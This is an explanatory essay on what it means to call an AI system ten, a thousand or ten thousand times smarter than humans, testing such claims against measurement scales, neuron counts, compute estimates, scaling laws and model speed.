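# What It Means to Call a Machine Many Times Smarter Than a Human

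## The claims, and what "times smarter" requires of a scale

Executives and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often say that future systems will be ten, a thousand or ten thousand times smarter than people. They call these systems *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks, or *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which means AI far beyond human ability. A multiple has to multiply some quantity, as "ten times heavier" multiplies weight, but nobody has settled which quantity "ten times smarter" multiplies. It might be computing power, speed of thought, the number of copies at work, the amount of stored knowledge, a score on an IQ test or the quality of the thinking itself. Some of these have a unit and a zero, so a multiple of them makes sense, but there are good reasons to doubt that a multiple of the others means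 anything.

### What Wang and Son have said

On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on X that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. He took a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had released the proof, which was found with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

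Wang gave no unit for the thousand. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes another line of the same post, where Wang writes that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". So Wang seems to distinguish intelligence from knowledge and practical work. But "smarter and more capable" combines them again, and "in every field" applies one factor to chess, surgery and diplomacy.

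Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank Group, has been using such figures for longer. At a company conference in Tokyo in October 2023, he predicted AGI within ten years, and AP quotes him as saying that it "will surpass the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times". Reuters (2023) reported his prediction that ASI would come in twenty years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. A longer Japanese account of the speech, Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）*, applies the 10,000 to humankind's total intelligence as well. Son told the audience that, at that factor, the right comparison is between a human and a goldfish rather than a human and a monkey, a ratio he took from counts of neurons.

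Eight months later, Son made a smaller claim about AGI. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) told shareholders that AGI "will only be as great as any human genius". ASI, which he described as a network of AGI models stimulating each other, would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans". Reporters who covered that month's shareholder meeting used other baselines. AI News (2024) reported that a genius-level AGI might be up to ten times more capable than an average person. In *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, Daniel (2024) applied the 10,000 figure for ASI to a comparison with "even the most intelligent person on the planet".

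In October 2024 Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the group's telecommunications company, went back to comparing AI with humanity as a whole. SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024) reports that he promised AGI with 10 times the intelligence "of humanity" and ASI with 10,000 times that "of humankind". AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) reports that Son told South Korea's president in a December 2025 meeting that AIs "will be 10,000 times smarter than us", which leaves unclear who "us" is.

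Reporters may have introduced some of this drift, but the AP quotation and the shareholder letter are Son's own words, and they describe AGI differently. Suppose that the intelligence of individuals can be added up, and that the world holds eight billion average people. AGI as Son described it in 2023, at ten times the total, would equal 80 billion average people. As he described it in 2024, it would equal one genius worth ten average people, which is smaller by a factor of eight billion. On the same assumptions, ASI's "10,000 times" could mean 10,000 average people if the baseline is one average person, 100,000 if it is one such genius, or 80 trillion if it is everybody.

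The sum assumes that intelligences add like weights, which may well be false. Two people who can't solve a problem separately may still be unable to solve it together. And "the total intelligence of humankind" could just as easily mean what humanity achieves by dividing its labor, rather than the sum of eight billion individual intelligences.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists had a version of this quarrel in the 1930s. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether anyone could measure human sensation, and ended in disagreement. One member argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add sensations. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had been debating, thought the members were disagreeing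 about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by the ways one can change all their numbers without making the scale unfit for its purpose.

The nominal scale, the weakest in his list, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. The other three scales carry information about amount.

An **ordinal scale** gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers show only which minerals are harder than others. Any transformation that keeps the order is therefore allowed, including squaring or cubing every positive value.

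An **interval scale** has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. One may replace each value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, which changes the size of the step and moves the zero. Differences between values and comparisons of those differences are meaningful, but ratios of the values are not.

On a **ratio scale**, such as length or weight, zero means none of the quantity, and the only way to convert between units is to multiply by a positive constant, as from feet to inches. A table twice as long as another in feet is therefore also twice as long in inches. Of the scales, only this one gives "times as much" a meaning.

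The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. For water at 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, the ratio is 2. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is 1.36. In kelvins they are 293.15 and 283.15, and the ratio is about 1.035, which makes the warmer water about 3.5% hotter. Only the kelvin ratio describes the water itself, because kelvins count from absolute zero, the lowest temperature there is. The Celsius scale counts from the freezing point of water, which was chosen for convenience.

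The same thing happens to test scores. Suppose two people, A and B, score 50 and 60 on an imaginary intelligence test, and a machine, C, scores 80.

| Change to every score | A | B | C | C ÷ A | Gap from B to C ÷ gap from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 | 80 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Multiply by 10 | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Add 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,060 | 1,080 | 1.03 | 2 |
| Subtract 49.997 | 0.003 | 10.003 | 30.003 | 10,001 | 2 |
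| Cube | 125,000 | 216,000 | 512,000 | 4.1 | 3.25 |

The order never changes. Adding or subtracting a constant also preserves every difference, so C stays 30 points above A. Yet C goes from 3% "smarter" than A to 10,000 times "smarter" only because the zero moves. This works for any pair of scores. If a human scores *h* and a machine scores a higher *m*, moving the zero to *c* makes the ratio (*m* − *c*) ÷ (*h* − *c*). The ratio grows without limit as *c* rises toward *h*, and setting *c* = (*kh* − *m*) ÷ (*k* − 1) produces any chosen multiple *k*. Cubing the scores, which only an ordinal scale permits, also changes how the gaps compare.

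A test has a natural zero, which is no right answers, but that score does not mean zero intelligence. Suppose A answers 50 questions correctly and C answers the same 50 and 30 more, so that C's score is 1.6 times A's. If the examiner adds 100 easy questions that both answer correctly, the scores become 150 and 180, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If the examiner instead drops 49 of the original questions that both got right, the scores become 1 and 31, and the ratio rises to 31. The choice of questions moves the zero and changes the ratio, even though neither A nor C has become any smarter.

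### Where intelligence falls

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, with the qualification that the tests "try to approximate interval scales". He saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be, observing that the attributes psychologists measure usually exist in an amount that is large compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures all lie far above absolute zero. If he was right about intelligence, measuring it from a true zero would show people differing by modest percentages, like the two samples of water, and a genius ten times as intelligent as the average person would be very unlikely.

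This doesn't permanently rule out a ratio scale of intelligence. A ratio scale requires a procedure for establishing that two ratios are equal, but Stevens denied that it always requires physically adding things together. He believed his own scale of loudness was a ratio scale because listeners could judge when one tone was twice as loud as another, and those judgments supplied the ratios. Later mathematics gave his stronger scales a firmer footing. Narens and Luce (1986) report that measurement in real numbers allows just three types of scale with rich symmetries and not too much redundancy, namely the ratio scale, the interval scale and one type between them. But a theorem about possible scales doesn't provide a procedure for establishing equal ratios of intelligence. Neither Wang nor Son has offered one, and Miyakawa came close to denying that there could be one. According to SoftBank's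 report of the speech in which he put ASI at 10,000 times humankind, he also predicted that people would no longer be able to measure intelligence with known methods such as IQ tests.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts some common measures of AI systems by Stevens's types. A model's place on a leaderboard is ordinal. A capability score estimated statistically from many test questions could be an interval measure, with an arbitrary zero. Training time, energy use and the number of adjustable values in a model are ratio measures. Leaderboard places and capability scores come closer to measuring how smart a system is, but only the ratio measures support a claim of "10,000 times", and they describe what goes into the system.

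"1000x" may just be an emphatic way of saying "vastly". That is a fair defense of Wang, whose worry about control requires only that AI be well ahead of people in every field. Son (2026), in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, likewise says only that ASI "will far surpass human intelligence", which needs no ratio scale. Son's earlier figures are harder to excuse. In 2023 he likened the difference between 10 and 10,000 to the difference between a monkey and a goldfish. In the 2024 letter, he went from ten thousand times human wisdom to suggesting that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. Accidents are countable, so the second figure is meaningful, but it follows from the first only if accidents fall in exact proportion as intelligence rises, and nothing in the letter supports that.

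### Faster, more or better

A way forward is to ask what kind of improvement the multiple describes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together.
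- A *quality superintelligence* carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the ones they can.

The guide compares them to the ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Time and number both have true zeros, so "10,000 times faster" and "10,000 times as many" have clear meanings. But the guide says it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor".

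In his 2023 speech, according to Kita City's account, Son explained these improvements by saying that an AI's strength depends on its hardware, training and inference. SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2025) went further and suggested that processing power and computational speed "may translate into raw intelligence". Checking that suggestion requires defining a few terms.

A *model* is a large file of numbers, together with the rules of arithmetic that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* builds the model from data. The numbers typically start out random, and a computer repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the outputs fit the data better. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers, and a *copy* is one running instance of it. Since a model is a file, its owner can load it onto as many machines as the budget allows. Every copy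 starts with the same abilities, whereas each new human expert takes decades to raise and teach.

*Compute* can mean a total, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, or a rate, the number available per second. A machine that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day. Ten thousand such machines running for a day would perform 10,000 times that total, and so would a single machine running for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Only the first arrangement also has 10,000 times the operations per second.

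Even for compute, the easiest item on the list to count, "10,000 times" can mean more than one thing. Son's figure is a good test case because it is so large that its possible meanings differ widely. It could mean that the machine does an hour of human thinking in 0.36 seconds, or that there are 10,000 workers thinking no faster than before. It could also mean 10,000 times the compute, 10,000 times the stored text or an IQ score multiplied by 10,000. For each meaning, we need to check whether the ratio exists at all and whether a system that has it would be any smarter.

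## Computing power as a measure of intelligence

### Neurons in fish, people and elephants

Son's figure of 10,000 comes from a comparison of brains. RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025) reports that, at his December 2025 meeting with South Korea's president, he used it for the difference between a human brain and that of a "goldfish in the pot". The ratio is based on the counts he gave in a 2023 speech of neurons, the cells that carry signals through a brain. Neuron counts have a true zero, so his number has a clear meaning and anyone can check it.

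The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, which held between about 79 and 95 billion. With a sample that small, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later count in five elderly women points to an average between 61 and 73 billion, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the gap. The 86 billion figure is still accurate enough for a comparison with fish. If Son is right, a goldfish should have about one ten-thousandth as many neurons, or 8.6 million.

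There is little evidence on the goldfish itself. In *Small-scale environmental enrichment and exercise enhance learning and spatial memory*, Abreu, Fernandes and colleagues (2019) counted cells in the goldfish telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain that fish need to navigate. They found an average of 0.86 million cells in fish from bare tanks and 1.12 million in fish kept with plants, toys and a current to swim against. These counts include both neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells, but exclude the rest of the brain.

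Whole-brain counts exist for other fish. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, found an average of 4.3 million neurons in female guppies, which weigh about half a gram. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, found between 0.58 million and 16.4 million neurons in Mozambique tilapia. Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, counted brain cells of every kind in eleven species, including zebrafish and brown trout. Only some of those cells are neurons, so dividing the number of human neurons by the total for a fish gives a minimum for the ratio of human to fish neurons.

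| Fish | Count in the whole brain | 86 billion ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| Tilapia with the fewest neurons | 0.58 million neurons | about 147,000 |
| Guppy, average | 4.3 million neurons | 20,000 |
| Tilapia with the most neurons | 16.4 million neurons | about 5,200 |
| Zebrafish, average | 8.9 million cells | more than 9,600 |
| Brown trout, average | 101 million cells | more than 850 |

As a count of neurons, then, Son's 10,000 is reasonable for a small fish. It is much harder to get from there to intelligence.

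One difficulty with treating a ratio of neurons as a ratio of intelligence is that neuron counts can vary widely within a species. All 80 tilapia came from the same few clutches of eggs, and Teles and colleagues made them differ by raising them for five or twelve months in tanks that held 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish. The fish with the most neurons had 28 times as many as the fish with the fewest. If a ratio of neurons were a ratio of intelligence, age and tank space would have made one tilapia 28 times as intelligent as another of the same stock. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in people. The nine human brains that Goriely discusses ranged from 62 to 95 billion neurons, a factor of 1.5, and all came from people without cognitive impairment.

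Neuron counts are related to ability. Marhounová and colleagues studied guppies that breeders had selected over five generations for large or small brains. The large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, and in earlier tests, fish from those lines had been better at learning about quantities and learning mazes. But this link supports at most a ranking by ability. Marhounová and colleagues also list other factors that affect a brain's capacity to process information, including the number of connections and how fast signals travel.

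Connections within the brain seem to matter a good deal in wrasses, a family of fish in which some species use rocks as tools to smash open shellfish. Estienne and colleagues found that the telencephalon made up 24% of brain mass in wrasses and 15% in the other fish, but it did not hold a significantly larger share of the brain's cells. The extra mass consisted largely of fibers linking the telencephalon to a structure lower in the brain, and a cell count does not include these fibers.

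The African elephant is the hardest case for neuron counts as a measure of intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, three times the human figure. By Son's reasoning, elephants would be three times as intelligent as people. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which is best known for helping to control movement, and many of them may serve the trunk. The cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and reasoning, held only 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in a human. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that humans' superior cognitive abilities are linked to the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

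They may well be right, but they had earlier proposed that the best guide was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human by that measure, and about a third as many by the new one. Researchers chose between the two measures based on which animal they already knew was smarter. That is a sensible way to look for the source of human ability, but it means that the count isn't an independent measure of intelligence. The choice also changes Son's ratio, because dividing the neurons in a human cortex by the cells in a goldfish telencephalon gives between 15,000 and 19,000, or more if the goldfish's glia are left out.

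### Ten thousand brains' worth of computing

Comparing a computer with a brain requires a common unit, usually arithmetic operations per second. Brains don't do arithmetic the way chips do, so researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does.

In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had programs that did similar work on images. He judged that matching a retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is some 75,000 times heavier, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

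*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways to estimate the answer. One starts from the brain's mechanisms. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, multiplying the lowest values gives 10¹³ operations per second, and multiplying the highest gives 10¹⁷. According to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Carlsmith worked for, 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a paper about connecting brains to computer networks, cites a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

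These estimates agree better than one might expect, given how differently people arrived at them, but the top of Carlsmith's range is still 10,000 times the bottom. That factor is as large as the multiple Son wants to express. The table shows how much compute "10,000 brains' worth" would be under each estimate, and how many brains a machine performing 10¹⁹ operations per second would equal.

| Estimate for one brain (operations per second) | 10,000 brains' worth | Brains' worth in the 10¹⁹ machine |
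|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²¹ | 100 |

If a computer has the computing power of 10,000 human brains by the low estimate of what one brain can compute, it has the computing power of one brain by the high estimate.

Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision that AI systems use. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 of these chips in 2024. If a human brain also performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, Meta's cluster had the computing power of about 16,000 brains at its peak rate. Llama 3.1 was among the better models of its year, but it made mistakes that few adults would make.

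Carlsmith's estimate doesn't conflict with that, because he claims that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough given the right software, which may be very hard to write. The same cluster would have 16,000 brains' worth of compute even if it were only rendering cartoons. SoftBank's chief executive suggests that processing power "may translate into raw intelligence", but that translation needs explaining, since it depends on the methods that turn operations into answers.

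### Effective compute and compute multipliers

AI researchers have a way of including better methods in the count. Suppose an older method needs 10²⁵ operations of training to reach some level of performance, and a newer one reaches the same level with 10²⁴. The newer method's *compute multiplier* is the first number divided by the second, which is 10. In general,

compute multiplier = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, at the same performance.

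*Effective compute* is the compute actually used times the multiplier, which gives the amount the older method would have needed to match the model. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, who define it as the increase in scale needed to match a model's performance "absent innovation".

A multiplier of 10 means that a training run that cost $100 million with the old method costs about $10 million with the new one, on the same hardware, and produces a model that performs exactly as well. The developer can save the $90 million, or spend the full $100 million on the new method and get the performance the old method would have reached with ten times the compute. The multiplier doesn't measure how much smarter that would make the model.

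The multiplier also depends on the level of performance at which one measures it. Some improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Others, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help large models more than small ones. An improvement of this second kind might cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 in a small training run and 100 in a large one, so the description "a 10x method" is incomplete without the scale and the method used for comparison.

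Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods are rough. Epoch AI's researchers reported in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their margin of error was five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Over four years, the slow rate compounds to a factor of about 11 and the fast rate to nearly 800. Epoch AI has also estimated that the physical compute in leading training runs grew about fourfold a year. If methods add a factor of three, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Redwood Research uses a slightly higher figure, about fifteenfold.

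If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it reaches 10,000 times its starting value in about 3.7 years. At fifteenfold a year, it takes about 3.4 years. Better methods alone, at threefold a year, would take more than eight years. If "10,000 times smarter" meant 10,000 times the effective compute, a model that much smarter would be an ordinary forecast for the near future, and models would already have become 10,000 times smarter over any recent period of about four years in which effective compute grew twelvefold to fifteenfold a year.

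### What more compute does to error

Researchers have measured fairly precisely how extra compute affects one aspect of a language model's performance, its ability to predict text. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

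No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because writers are partly unpredictable. What remains after subtracting that unavoidable part is the *reducible error*, and a *scaling law* is a formula for how it falls as compute rises. Take the law

reducible error = *k* × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵,

where *C* is the training compute and *k* is a constant. The exponent means that error shrinks in proportion to the twentieth root of compute. With ten times the compute, the error is 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ = 0.89 of what it was, a cut of 11%. With 10,000 times, it is 10⁻⁰·² = 0.63 of what it was.

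| Compute multiplied by | Reducible error left | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 100 | 79% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% |
| about 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 10% | 90% |
| 10⁸⁰ | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The last row gives the compute needed to make the error 10,000 times smaller. Its exponent is about the same as the one in common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

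A compute multiplier does not change these percentages. Under this law, a method with a multiplier of 10 has the same effect as making *C* ten times larger, which lowers the whole curve by 11% once. Another 11% reduction still requires another tenfold increase. Getting a larger reduction from each tenfold increase would require a method that changes the exponent.

The value 0.05 comes from work that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, though they applied it to the whole loss and did not subtract an unavoidable part. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind separated the unavoidable loss from the reducible error. Their formula implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible error when a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute then cuts that error by 30%, and 10,000 times cuts it by about three-quarters, although the total loss flattens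 out as it nears the unavoidable part. Increasing compute 10,000 times divides the error by only about 1.6 under the first exponent and about 4 under the second.

Even the factor by which a model improves depends on the formula for error. In the OpenAI results, a millionfold increase in compute reduced the loss from about 6 to about 3, which makes the larger model twice as good by that measure. But a loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 403 for the right continuation, and a loss of 3 to 1 in 20, so the larger model is 20 times as good when measured by probability. Both factors describe the same predictions, and neither is a better measure of how much more intelligent the model became.

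### Does ability grow with the logarithm of compute?

A stronger claim about compute concerns ability itself. It holds that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of ability, whether the increase is from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. In symbols,

ability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*),

where *a* is the ability at *C* = 1 and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Ten thousand is four tenfold increases, so 10,000 times the compute adds 4*b*. Redwood Research reasons in this way when it guesses that tenfold effective compute buys somewhat more than one standard deviation of professional skill, along with more and faster copies.

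If the claim is true, it undermines the phrase "10,000 times smarter", because the logarithm turns a multiple of compute into an addition to ability. If *b* is 10 points, a system with 10,000 times the compute gains 40 points, whatever it scored before. Compute has a true zero, but the formula gives ability on an interval scale, so the 40-point gain is meaningful but the ratio of the two scores is not.

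Some evidence supports measuring intelligence by the logarithm of computing power. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high school students. Each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount, both for training compute and for the time the model spent thinking before it answered. On many tests, the success rate plotted against the logarithm of effective compute follows a related, S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens near 100%. Different tests often take a similar number of tenfold increases in compute to go from mostly wrong to mostly right, which is a reason to prefer the logarithm to other ways of rescaling compute.

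Test designers produce part of the regular relationship between test scores and the logarithm of compute. They want a test to separate today's models, so they include questions of varying difficulty and seldom publish one that every model already passes. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink near the top however fast the underlying ability is growing. A straight line in the middle of such a curve shows how compute relates to the score on that set of questions, but it is much less certain that ability in general grows with the logarithm of compute.

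Critics of scaling point out that each equal step forward needs exponentially more resources. Computer scientists usually take this as a bad sign in a method, because trying every possibility one by one behaves the same way. On this view, the industry's success shows mainly that companies found a great deal of money to spend. The critics are right about the resources needed, but that doesn't mean the progress is small. Defenders of scaling reasonably reply that a small fall in average error can bring a large gain in what a system can do.

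A small drop in a language model's loss can reflect a large gain in ability, because the loss is an average over every word in a text. Most words are easy to predict from grammar and topic, and only a few depend on following an argument or working out a sum. Suppose one word in a hundred is of the second kind, the model's average loss on those words is 5, and its average loss over the whole text is 2. Those words then contribute 0.05 of the 2, so a model that learned to reason well enough to predict all of them perfectly would lower its loss by only 2.5%.

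Errors also compound over long tasks. If any mistake is fatal, a system that fails at 5% of steps completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If 10,000 times the compute cuts the failure rate by 37%, to about 3.2%, the system completes the task 4% of the time, nearly seven times as often. But the longest task it can finish half the time grows only from about 14 steps to 22, so compounding by itself is a weaker argument than defenders sometimes claim. This calculation also assumes that failures per step fall in proportion to the loss, and for some skills they may fall much faster.

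OpenAI's own models provide better evidence. GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4, in 2023, about 2 × 10²⁵. Compute rose by a factor of 5,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, half of Son's figure. With an exponent of 0.05, that increase would cut the error by only 35%, or by nearly half if methods also improved threefold in each of the four years. Yet GPT-2 could barely keep a story coherent for a page, while GPT-4 scored higher than most human applicants on the entrance exam for American law schools. Someone who knew only the percentage would have badly underestimated this change, and knowing the factor of 5,000 would not have told them whether to expect a high exam score or a slightly better story.

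## Thinking faster

### A year of thought in 53 minutes

A multiple of speed is easier to interpret than a multiple of compute. *Serial speed* is how fast one mind, or one copy of a model, gets through a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. If a machine takes one hour to go through the same steps that take a person ten, it has ten times the person's serial speed. Such multiples are meaningful because time has a true zero. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes about 53 minutes.

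Bostrom described such a mind in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces. His example is a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. At 10,000 times the original's speed, it would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since eight hours of reading would take 2.9 seconds and four years of work would take three and a half hours. Bostrom also imagines watching a dropped teacup fall "over the course of several hours", which is somewhat too long. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one meter, and that would feel like 75 minutes.

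A pure speed-up makes thoughts come sooner but doesn't change which thoughts the mind can have. If the emulated person would reason from some evidence to a wrong conclusion, an emulation running 10,000 times faster reaches the same wrong conclusion 10,000 times sooner. It then has time to check its work before a deadline, which may help a great deal. But it can't have an idea that the slow version wouldn't reach in any amount of time, which is why the novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would gain human insight by running very fast.

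Speed can still win contests. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robot hand with a high-speed camera, which can beat a person at rock-paper-scissors every time by reacting to the shape the person's hand is forming. People with quicker reactions tend to have somewhat higher IQ scores, but the robot hand wins without any strategy.

### Fast components and fast thought

Arguments that machines could think enormously faster than humans usually start with hardware. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom argues that the components of digital minds could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. The first figure is a processor's clock rate, about two billion ticks per second, divided by a neuron's maximum firing rate, about 200 times per second. Nautilus traces such comparisons to the book *The Computer and the Brain*, by the computer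 pioneer John von Neumann.

In a 2025 book, the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more cautious version that happens to match Son's number. Suppose a chip needs 1,000 ticks to do the work of one neuron firing once. At a billion ticks per second, it can do that work a million times per second. A fast neuron fires about a hundred times per second, so the chip is 10,000 times faster.

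Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects that every useful step of a model's computation takes far more than one tick. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, a tick lasts about 0.7 billionths of a second. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model's basic operation, multiplying two large grids of numbers, takes at least 4.5 millionths of a second, or about 6,300 ticks, and around 100 millionths of a second to use the chip efficiently. A large model has to do about 200 of these multiplications in sequence to produce one *token*, which is a word or part of a word. At 100 millionths of a second each, they take about 20 thousandths of a second per token, or 50 tokens per second.

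A chip that ticks ten million times faster than a neuron fires takes 28 million ticks to produce one token, so it produces tokens more slowly than a neuron can fire.

Fast parts don't guarantee fast thought in people either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the human senses take in about a billion bits of information per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but that the whole person processes only about ten. A typist writing 120 words per minute is near that rate, because English carries roughly one bit per letter. Inferring the speed of human thought from the speed of the senses would overestimate it by a factor of about 100 million, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained the gap.

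Erdil also concluded that no model of the time thought faster than people in any meaningful sense, because a brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 tokens per second or more. This argument is less convincing because it compares computing power rather than speed. A person whose brain has enough computing power to produce 1,000 tokens per second still takes about a second to type a word.

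The rate of 50 tokens per second was not a physical limit either. In the comments on the post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a model its own circuit. The engineer estimated that this would run a million times faster than a brain but take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an Nvidia H100 chip. Erdil replied that even light would take too long to cross hardware that large. So the speed of components is a good reason to think that machines could become much faster than people, but we can't work out from it how much faster.

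### How fast current models are

Token rates have risen a lot since Erdil's post. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. In June, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced more than 1,000 tokens per second from a trillion-parameter model. Erdil equates 50 tokens with about 20 words, so these rates are roughly 300 and 400 words per second, compared with about one for a person typing quickly.

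Companies now sell serial speed as a separate product. Xiaomi charged three times its usual price for about ten times the speed. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026) that OpenAI charges six times the standard price to run its later GPT-6.1 Sol model up to eight times faster.

Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says that the extra speed involves no loss of quality. If so, it would be odd to call GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times smarter in Ultrafast mode than in the standard service, since the same model is giving answers of the same quality, only faster. Xiaomi nevertheless suggests that at 1,000 tokens per second "speed itself begins to transmute into intelligence", because a model can try dozens of lines of reasoning in the time it used to spend on one. That helps anyone in a hurry, but a more patient user could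 get the same benefit by letting the slow version run for longer.

A model reads faster than it writes because all the words of a document are already there, so it can process many of them at once. An adult who reads 240 words per minute needs about seven hours for a book of 100,000 words. A current model can begin answering questions about a text that long within about a minute, which makes it at least 400 times as fast, though a fair comparison would also check how much each understood.

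The gap is much smaller for whole tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the software tasks they complete. It gives no exact times, because they vary greatly with the company running the model. Serial speed explains only part of the difference. Many agents write code much faster than people, but METR attributes much of the gap to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program correctly on the first try and have less to look up. A person who knew the material as well would also skip those steps.

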